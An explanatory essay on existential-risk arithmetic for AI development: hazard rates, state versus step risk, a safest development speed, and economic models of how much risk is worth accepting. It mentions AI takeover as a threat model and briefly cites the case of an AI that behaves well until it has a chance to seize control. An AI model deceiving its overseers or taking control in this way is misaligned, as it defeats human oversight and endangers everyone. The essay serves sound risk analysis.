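# Deciding when and how fast to develop AI when existential risk accumulates over time

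## How a small monthly risk adds up

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, most often because people permanently lose control of it. If they are right, choosing how fast to develop AI is a decision under risk, a kind of decision that economists and philosophers have studied for decades. The risk is more accurately described as spread over every month in which people build and run more capable systems than as a single gamble, which is how public debate tends to treat it. The monthly risk grows as the systems improve, and safety research can reduce it.

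Policy proposals have started to measure risk by the month. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a rule that each leading AI company must stay below a 1 percent existential risk per month. The group offers the figure as an example and admits that it is in one sense enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

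### Roulette and surgery

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained in February 2026 that governments let private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In Russian roulette, one pull of the trigger decides the outcome, and a player who declines to play loses nothing.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The disease is unlikely to kill the patient on any given day, but the daily risks accumulate. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. It stands for developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability. The disease stands for background risk, the dangers that continue while a technology is delayed. These include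 the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day and other threats to civilization. Because refusing the operation is also dangerous, the patient has to decide both whether to have it and when.

The usual tool for both decisions is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. When the values measure how strongly the decision-maker prefers each outcome, the sum is called expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximizing expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends.

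Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operation kills one patient in five today and gives the rest 20 more years. Its expected value is 0.8 × 20 = 16 years. Suppose also that surgeons will have reduced the operative risk to 18 percent a month from now. If the disease kills 1 percent of patients a month, waiting a month and then operating is worth 0.99 × 0.82 × 20 years plus the month itself, or about 16.3 years, so the patient should wait. If the disease kills 5 percent a month and the surgical risks are the same, waiting is worth only about 15.7 years, so the patient should have the operation today.

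Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and acknowledges the restriction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, even though many living people care about them. Haggstrom also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Russell's remark was partly about consent too, since the players are private firms and the gun points at everybody. Bostrom has a good answer to the idea that nothing is lost by declining the gamble, but he doesn't address consent.

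The surgery analogy also places all the danger from AI itself in a single operation, and this mismatch matters more for the arithmetic. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a continuous run of advances and deployments, and expects the structure of the argument to carry over. It carries over only in part, because getting through one month with a dangerous system doesn't end the danger the way surviving surgery does. The developer faces the next month with the same system or a stronger one.

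### Rates and probabilities

The hazard rate, written λ, measures a danger that recurs every month. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use the same quantity for machine parts and call it the failure rate. IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines it as the probability density of failure at a given moment divided by the probability that the part has lasted until then.

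Take λ = 1 percent a month. After one month the chance that no catastrophe has happened is 0.99. The second month's danger threatens only a world that got through the first, which leaves 0.99 × 0.99, and twelve months leave 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. If the danger acts continuously instead of in monthly jumps, the product becomes an exponential, and three short formulas cover everything:

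- cumulative hazard, H: the hazard rate added up over the period (for a constant rate, λ times the length of the period);
- survival probability, Q = e^(−H): the chance of no catastrophe by the end of the period;
- probability of catastrophe: 1 − e^(−H).

At 1 percent a month, H is 0.12 after a year and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. After ten years, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent. Simply adding the monthly risks gives 12 percent for one year, which is a decent approximation, but an impossible 120 percent for ten years.

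The formula can also be used to find H from the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 75 percent, Q = 1/4 and H = ln 4, or about 1.39. The 75 percent figure also comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It is the risk of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which the group assumes would take 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, H would average 0.077 a month, nearly eight times the 1 percent threshold.

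The risk need not be spread evenly over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model on the same example but assumes that danger climbs steeply with capability. The hazard rate starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20 a month, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard, H, falling in the last three months. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate per unit of time, not a probability. One day at 1.20 a month adds 0.04 to H, which means a chance of catastrophe of about 4 percent. A whole month at that rate adds 1.2. Because the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends only on the total hazard, that month carries a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, the same as ten years at 1 percent a month.

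This is also why a probability is hard to interpret without its period. Gan cites lower estimates than the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, including Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The first probability is three times the second, but its average hazard rate is about 250 times as high because it covers 18 months rather than 78 years. Much of that larger gap arises because the AI Futures Project's number applies to the most dangerous stretch of development, whenever it comes, while the 2022 estimate also averages in decades that may be much less dangerous.

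### Whether the total stays finite

The philosopher David Thorstad separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is p in each of N periods, cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that writers who confuse the two make enormous achievements look tiny. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many of the writers he discusses put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent.

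What would it take to survive indefinitely? Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists, give the exact condition. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is above zero if and only if cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. (They count only catastrophes of human making. They cite an estimate that natural ones strike less than once in 870,000 years.)

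A constant hazard rate fails this test however small it is, because H grows in proportion to time. At 1 percent a year, Q is 37 percent after a century and about 1 in 22,000 after a thousand years, and it keeps falling toward zero. If the rate instead starts at the same 1 percent a year but halves every decade, the first decade adds about 0.072 to H, the second 0.036, and the third 0.018. The total over all time never exceeds 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 13 percent.

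Even if a hazard rate falls forever, catastrophe is eventually certain if the rate falls too slowly. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and declines in proportion to 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of years elapsed. After nine years it is down to a tenth of its starting value, but H equals 0.01 × ln(1 + t), which has no upper limit, so the probability of catastrophe approaches 1. This may take a very long time. After a million years H has reached only 0.138, less than the halving world accumulates in total. For anyone planning over decades or centuries, the size of H over that period matters far more than whether H eventually grows without limit.

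Nobody knows whether the hazard is constant or halving, so someone who gives a 90 percent chance to the first and 10 percent to the second should average the two survival probabilities using those weights. The long-run result is 0.1 × 87 percent, or close to 9 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the danger fades. The hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period is called the time of perils.

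### What a risky future is worth

The other half of an expected value is the benefit, and benefits from AI would also arrive over time. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. With a discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. If a catastrophe would end the benefit, it also has to be multiplied by the chance that it arrives at all, which under a constant hazard rate is e^(−λt). The two factors combine into e^(−(r + λ)t). Added up over all future years, a constant benefit of u per year is therefore worth

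u / (r + λ).

At a discount rate r of 3 percent a year, a rate that both Bostrom and Gan use, a benefit of 1 per year has a present value of 33 if there is no hazard. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year lowers that value to 25, and a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, or 12 percent a year, lowers it to 6.7.

A risk that recurs every year reduces the value of the future far more than the same risk taken once. A single 11 percent chance of catastrophe, followed by perfect safety, lowers that value from 33 to about 30. Running the same risk every year lowers it to 6.7. Anyone who mistakes the yearly risk for a one-time risk will therefore overvalue the future by a factor of more than four.

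λ and r do the same job in the formula but have different origins. The hazard rate is a fact about the world, which people can change. The discount rate, in the sense that matters here, expresses how much less someone cares about later benefits merely because they are later. Bostrom keeps the two apart for this reason: the models already count the risk of dying before a benefit arrives, so a discount rate that included it would count it twice. With r = 0 the formula becomes u/λ, which for u = 1 is simply the expected number of years until the catastrophe. Bostrom uses this for individual lives. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.0007 a year, and someone who kept that rate forever could expect 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years.

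For humanity as a whole, setting r to zero can make it impossible to rank plans by expected value. If the hazard rate falls fast enough that Q levels off above zero, a constant benefit that continues forever has infinite expected value, and so does any other plan with some chance of lasting forever, however slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite value as one of four challenges to expected utility theory. Another is imprecise probability, which is hard to avoid when nobody has measured λ.

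### Two meanings of "gradual", and three choices

People call AI risk gradual in two senses. In the first, the catastrophe is sudden and only its chance is spread over time, as with an earthquake that may strike in any year. Hazard rates fit this case exactly. In the second, which some writers call accumulative risk, many smaller losses add up to an existential catastrophe without any single decisive event. Using a hazard rate then requires a somewhat arbitrary line for when the catastrophe has happened. The AI Futures Project runs into this problem even with AI takeover, which it expects to take many steps. The line could be the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or the day a billion people are dead. The earlier date is vague and hard to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene well before the later one.

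Developers and governments can affect the total danger by choosing how fast to do the research that raises AI capability, when to deploy the resulting systems, and how many resources to devote to safety. The first two choices are distinct because a company may build a system and then delay its release. Bostrom treats the time until such a system exists and the pause before its release as separate variables, and considers the pause more open to deliberate choice. Safety work competes with the other two for resources. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers, and the full-speed scenario assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Based on a fit to the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan also assumes that a month of safety research at that 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

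In this model, more spending on safety lowers λ at any given level of capability and pace of progress. The effect of slower research is less obvious, because some danger accrues with each month spent at a given level of technology and some with each advance to a new level. A slower pace means more months for the same number of advances.

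## Risk from having a technology and risk from advancing it

State risk is danger that accrues each month we stay at a given level of technology, while step risk, sometimes called transition risk, accrues with each advance to a new level. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, and the philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in *The Precipice* (2020). Asteroids are a typical state risk. A large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could arrive.

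A single technology can pose both kinds of risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered the risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was a step risk, and it ended with the test. The risk of nuclear war is a state risk. It has lasted as long as the weapons have, and it changes with relations among the countries that own them.

Gan divides the danger from AI in the same way. A model in use may act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs, so this is a state risk. Training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown is a step risk. If a developer pauses capability research, the step risk stops during the pause, but the state risk from existing models continues.

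Nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from having a technology and how much comes from advancing it. Gan assumes that the two are equal throughout full-speed development. The EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It suggests that most existential risk comes from steps, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks tend to be step risks. Nuclear arsenals don't fit that generalization well, since people made them and the danger has lasted for eighty years.

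### The hidden threshold

Step risk behaves like an unknown threshold, such as a trip wire that may lie somewhere along a dark corridor. Each new meter a person walks could contain the wire, but the meters already covered are safe, and so is standing still. Walking faster would make the person hit any wire sooner, but wouldn't change whether they hit one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of a fatal threshold between today's capability, A = 0, and some higher level, A = 1, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Advancing to A = 0.5 then carries a 10 percent risk. If that advance causes no catastrophe, the risk of going from A = 0.5 to A = 1 is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent, whether the developers continue at once or wait fifty years first.

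The step hazard, k(A), is the probability per unit of capability that the threshold lies in the next small stretch, given that it was not in any earlier one. If capability grows at speed v, the hazard rate per month is λ = k(A) × v. Doubling v doubles the hazard in each month but halves the number of months, so the cumulative hazard, H, stays the same. H is the sum of k(A) over all the levels crossed, which in the example is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

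If the risk comes only from advancing the technology, reaching A = 0.5 unharmed shows that 0.5 is safe. If it comes from having the technology (state risk), survival is much weaker evidence, because even at a hazard rate of 1 percent a month a world usually gets through the year. Two people can therefore look at the same uneventful year of AI deployment and reasonably disagree about whether today's systems are safe to keep.

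The threshold reading also requires the catastrophe to follow promptly once somebody crosses the threshold. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of step risk is an AI with "unknown but immediate impact". But Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. An AI system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to take control would be an example. The world could then already be past the threshold without anyone knowing, and halting development would not be safe.

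If speed cancels out, stopping reduces total risk but slowing down does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that under pure step risk a complete halt is the safest course, because the world never reaches the more dangerous levels of technology. A world that advances at a tenth of the speed still reaches all of them eventually. Going slowly would at least postpone a catastrophe, which matters to everyone who lives in the meantime.

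### Passing through danger quickly

State risk works against slowness. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove this with a change of variable. The usual way to calculate H is to go month by month and add up the hazard rate at whatever level of technology the world has in that month. One can equally go level by level. Crossing a small stretch of technology dA at speed dA/dt takes a time of dA divided by that speed, and for that long the world faces the hazard rate λ(A). So

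H = ∫ λ(A(t)) dt = ∫ λ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The speed is now in the denominator, so moving faster through any stretch reduces what that stretch adds to H, however dangerous the stretch is. If H was finite, the acceleration lowers it. If H was infinite, speeding up a limited stretch subtracts only a finite amount, so H stays infinite and catastrophe remains certain. The proof that acceleration never raises H relies on the hazard rate depending on A alone and on A continuing to rise, so that the world crosses every level once.

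In another invented example, a technology is most dangerous at an intermediate level. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a month at the first level, 2 percent a month at the second, and zero from the third level on. If the world spends 12 months at each of the two risky levels, H is 0.012 + 0.24 = 0.252, and the probability of catastrophe is 22 percent. At double speed, it spends 6 months at each, so H falls to 0.126 and the probability to 12 percent.

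People living through the faster version would have trouble believing that it was the safer one, because they face all of that 12 percent risk in the first year. People in the slower version face 1.2 percent that year because they have not yet reached the dangerous level, but they stay at that level longer once they reach it.

The result does not cover cases where one level of technology arrives early but the next does not. Suppose developers rush to the second level in 6 months, but the third still arrives in month 24. They then spend 18 months at the dangerous second level instead of 12, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 22 to 31 percent. The theorem therefore supports a company rushing out a dangerous AI system only if the rush also brings forward whatever will end the danger.

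A permanent acceleration can keep the cumulative hazard H finite when it would otherwise grow without limit. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year divided by A, and A is 1 today. If A grows by a fixed 0.02 each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep H finite, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. If A instead grows by a compounding 2 percent a year, H never exceeds 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 61 percent.

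Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate how much speed helps in practice. They assume a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year today and a 65 percent chance of long-run survival, then let the world leap ahead by ten years of technological progress overnight. H falls by 0.011, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Survival becomes more likely, as the theorem requires, but the gain is small for ten years of progress.

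### Standing still

Permanent stagnation is the extreme case of slowness. If technology stops for good while the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk was probably much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavy industrialization and biological hazards again. If this happened enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

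Even if stagnation would eventually lead to catastrophe, that could take a long time. At 0.1 percent a year, a century of stagnation carries a risk of about 10 percent, and the risk takes nearly 700 years to reach one half. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the argument, contributors objected that rushing toward the coming peak in risk may be a mistake if today's risk is low and the peak is high enough.

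The force of this objection depends on the time horizon. Suppose that passing the peak carries a 75 percent risk (an H of 1.39) and that perfect safety follows. At 0.1 percent a year, standing still would take almost 1,400 years to become as risky. Someone who cares mostly about the next few centuries should therefore prefer to stand still, but someone who cares only about whether humanity survives indefinitely should still prefer the peak, because it offers a 25 percent chance of that and permanent stagnation offers none.

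Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. They also describe a case in which acceleration shortens civilization's life expectancy. If catastrophe is certain either way, a world that stagnates at a very low hazard rate has a far longer life expectancy than one that moves quickly to a higher rate and stays there.

The stagnation argument also gives little reason to oppose a temporary pause. A five-year halt at 0.1 percent a year adds 0.005 to H, or about half a percentage point of risk. The risk from a halt depends on when in development it happens. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard rises from about 0.0024 a month at the start of the 18 months of full-speed development to 0.60 a month at the end, even with the safety knowledge the laboratory has gained by then. A one-month halt therefore carries a risk of about 0.2 percent at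 the start and about 45 percent at the end, though the risk at the end would be lower if the laboratory learned something during that month that made its systems safer. Both hazard rates are assumptions of the scenario.

Delaying AI also leaves the world exposed to every other state risk, and estimates of those risks vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's figure of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Converted to a yearly rate, that is roughly a hundredth of the rate in the Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulation. The same paper estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raise natural risk by only 0.0001 percent, so it favors delay. It still favors delay after adding nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, though it doesn't include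 engineered pandemics. The 1 percent estimate is the weak point, because if AI risk is a pure step risk with a fixed danger per step, a year's delay lowers it only if people use the year to make the step safer.

### The safest speed

A technology that carries both kinds of danger has a cumulative hazard with two parts. Gan writes it as

H = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA + ∫ k(A) dA,

where h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any safety knowledge. Only the state part depends on speed. In Gan's scenario each part supplies half of an H of 1.39, which corresponds to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. If developers took twice as long and had exactly the same safety knowledge at each level of capability, the state half would double and the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. Infinite speed would remove the state half and still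 leave a 50 percent risk. The condition about safety knowledge is doing a lot of work here, because in Gan's full model the knowledge grows during a delay, and this can reverse the result.

In the formula, a step is also equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption by making the step hazard per month proportional to v^ζ (ζ is the Greek letter zeta). One unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the step hazard per unit is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the hazard per unit, as the economist Charles Jones assumes in a 2016 "Russian roulette" model of technology and again in a 2024 model of AI risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, so the total step risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers even the step risk.

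The right value of ζ depends on what happens when several risky experiments run at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a city can monitor its wastewater for new diseases at the same cost however many biological experiments are under way, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. If governments also respond to faster growth by spending more on safety, they find that acceleration can reduce step risk even at some values of ζ above 1. But they warn that their equations understate the cost of covering simultaneous experiments with one safety measure. For AI, ζ could plausibly be above 1, because evaluators who have three months to test a model before its successor arrives will probably catch more problems than evaluators who have three weeks. This is a guess about how laboratories work, and nobody has estimated the exponent.

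When the step hazard is convex in speed, which means that ζ is above 1, the two dangers pull in opposite directions and there is a safest speed between them. Suppose developers have one unit of capability to cover at a constant speed v. Assume a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of v² a month. The journey takes 1/v months, so the state hazard contributes 0.01/v and the step hazard contributes v² × 1/v = v. In total,

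H = 0.01/v + v.

| Speed v (units a month) | Months | State part | Step part | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 41% |

H is lowest where its slope, −0.01/v² + 1, equals zero, which happens at v = 0.1. At that speed the journey takes ten months, H is 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent. Either doubling or halving the speed raises H to 0.25.

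With a state hazard of h and a step hazard of k × v², the safest speed is the square root of h/k, and the lowest possible H is twice the square root of h × k. The safest speed therefore depends only on the ratio of h to k. If both hazards are four times as large at some higher level of capability, the lowest possible H there is also four times as large, but the safest speed does not change. If only the state hazard rises, developers should advance through that level faster. Gan assumes that safety knowledge lowers both hazards in the same proportion. If so, a given stock of knowledge reduces the risk without changing the safest speed.

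Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since reorganized their paper around this minimum. In the 2024 version, they argued that speeding up technology in all sectors at once lowers long-run risk, except in cases of extreme policy failure or when acceleration is itself dangerous. In the version of December 23, 2025, they look for the growth rate that minimizes risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no tradeoff. They now present the argument as a correction to studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They also bring up the convex case earlier in the paper. On an early page, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they explain that convexity can make the safest growth rate finite, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains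 positive."

That claim is more careful than the 2024 headline, and a positive rate can still be very slow. In the example above, cutting the state hazard to 0.0001 a month lowers the safest speed to 0.01, at which the journey takes more than eight years. Any state risk rules out a permanent halt for anyone who wants to minimize long-run risk. But we can't tell whether AI developers today are above or below the safest speed without estimates of h and k, and neither has been measured for AI.

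### Capability and safety on separate clocks

The acceleration theorem uses a single variable, A, to represent everything that affects the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define A broadly enough to include vaccines as well as engineered viruses, and knowledge of how to deter a nuclear attack as well as how to launch one. Accelerating A makes all of these arrive sooner, in the same order. Stagnation stops all of them, including safety research. The proof that stagnation is fatal therefore does not apply to a pause in AI capability research during which safety research continues.

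Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply the counterexample themselves. Let the hazard rate be

λ = A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2).

Here A is capability, and more of it is always more dangerous. The other factor represents policies and protective tools, which improve over time regardless of how fast capability grows. If capability grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). When k is below 1, H is 1/(1 − k), which is finite. With k = 0.5, for instance, H is 2 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 14 percent. If capability alone speeds up, so that k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls forever, but so slowly that H grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

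A milder change to the same formula shows which kind of speed is harmful. Starting from k = 0.5, we can double the speed at which one or both factors run through time by replacing t with 2t in each factor we speed up.

| What changes | H | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 14% |
| Capability and safety both run twice as fast | 1.00 | 37% |
| Only capability runs twice as fast | 2.57 | 8% |
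| Only safety runs twice as fast | 0.81 | 44% |
| Capability stops at today's level, safety continues | 1.00 | 37% |

Speeding up both capability and safety cuts H in half, as the theorem requires. Speeding up capability alone raises H, and speeding up safety alone lowers it the most. A permanent halt to capability is survivable here because the protective factor keeps improving. The percentages come from an invented formula and are not estimates of the actual odds, but the ranking shows why the speed of "technology" as a whole is often the wrong thing to argue about.

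Bostrom calls the alternative differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this may well be better than changing the speed of all technology, and give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, treats dangerous capability and defensive capacity as separate stocks. It argues that profit and strategic advantage push private firms to build up capability, while much of the benefit of defense goes to rivals and future generations. If so, undirected acceleration will tend to increase dangerous capability more than defense.

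For AI, the practical issue is which safeguards improve as capability advances and which improve only as time passes. Laws and institutions mostly belong to the second group. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the time that new legal rules take as one reason to scale a technology up slowly. They show how to extend their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time. The rate at which this happens may fall, but does not rise, with wider use, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Technical safety research is harder to classify. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so better systems may speed up safety work along with everything else, and to that extent the original theorem becomes more applicable again.

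The same distinction applies to slowing down. In the formula above, halving the speed of both capability and safety doubles H to 4 and cuts the chance of survival from 14 percent to 2 percent. A slowdown that also slows safety research, for example by cutting the computing power available for all AI research, could therefore do harm where a limit on capability research alone would help.

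## How much continuing risk is worth accepting

People develop AI because they expect benefits, and many would accept more risk than the safest speed carries to get them. How much more depends on both facts and values. Recent estimates of the acceptable one-time risk of extinction range from about ten in a million to 97 percent, mostly because of differences in values.

### When to stop

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a constant hazard rate λ. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off. The hazard then falls to zero, and the survivors' consumption stays forever at the level it has reached.

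After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the survival probability Q is e^(−λT). Let u(c) be the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with the utility of being dead set at zero. Expected utility is then proportional to

e^(−λT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) through growth, where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It costs λ × u(c) through the chance of extinction. Dividing both by λ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

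continue while g/λ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The discount rate and the size of the population cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version, puts v at about 6 for the United States today. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, which is about 6 times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

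Suppose g is 10 percent a year and λ is 1 percent a year. Both rates are assumptions, and Jones calls his hazard rates "completely made up". The ratio g/λ is then 10, which exceeds v's starting value of 6, so society should start. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility has an upper limit that no amount of consumption can exceed. Setting today's consumption at 1:

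- With γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means that consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, H is 0.4, and the probability of extinction is 33 percent.
- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 57 percent above today's level. That takes 4.5 years, and the probability of extinction is 4 percent.

These results match the paper's. The same formulas give the answer for other hazard rates, still with g at 10 percent:

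| Hazard rate λ | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% a year | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% a year | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 0.1% a year | 940 | 61% | 27 | 3% |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, g/λ is only 5, so society should never start using the technology. With logarithmic utility, a safer technology leads to a higher total risk, because society uses it for so much longer. The cumulative hazard at the stopping point is 1 − 6λ/g, so as λ falls it approaches 1, which means a 63 percent chance of extinction. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, society would stop only after 940 years of 10 percent growth, which nobody expects, but the pattern is visible at 0.5 percent too. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent.

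The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent a month looks very permissive by this rule. It equals 12 percent a year, so with v at 6, AI would have to raise consumption by more than 72 percent a year to justify that risk.

People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. If γ = 2 and AI brings 10 percent growth, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard rate of up to 4 percent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8 percent. Jones observes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to accept the risk.

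The model makes stopping easier than it would be in practice. All the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how intensively society uses AI, and switching the AI off also ends any state risk from existing systems. Jones also leaves out safety research that could lower λ, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model. Since its code was corrected in August 2025, it finds that a pause is optimal in some cases.

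### Small probabilities of extinction

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk when it adopts AI, and annual growth then rises from 2 to 10 percent. With nearly logarithmic utility, adoption is worthwhile at any extinction risk below 35 percent. The threshold falls to 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the threshold with γ = 2 would be only 7.1 percent, because fairly well-off people are already near the upper limit of utility.

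In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach much stricter limits. They assume γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. A planner acting for humanity would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With γ = 2 the limit is about 0.001 percent, and with γ = 1 it is 45 percent.

In another version of the model, the hazard rate rises with consumption toward a permanent ceiling. The highest acceptable ceiling is 0.009 percent a year with γ = 1.5. With γ = 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit, and a planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year would accept a ceiling as high as 1.65 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would last only about 60 more years on average.

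Much of the gap between the two papers comes from the assumed value of life. Growiec and Prettner treat life at the subsistence minimum as no better than death. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which, with γ = 1.5, makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 years, based on what people actually pay to avoid danger. Substituting 6 for 430 in Growiec and Prettner's main case, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. A realistic degree of risk aversion is therefore not enough to produce their finding that almost no risk is tolerable.

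Their results on willingness to pay are less exposed to this problem because they use γ = 1, which implies a more ordinary value of life, about 11 years of consumption. If successful AI brings 30 percent growth, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at that growth rate, it sets society back only about seven years.

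Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually tolerant of existential risk. If so, the decision may reflect a lower γ than the one economists estimate for the public.

### Longer lives

AI that speeds up growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3.

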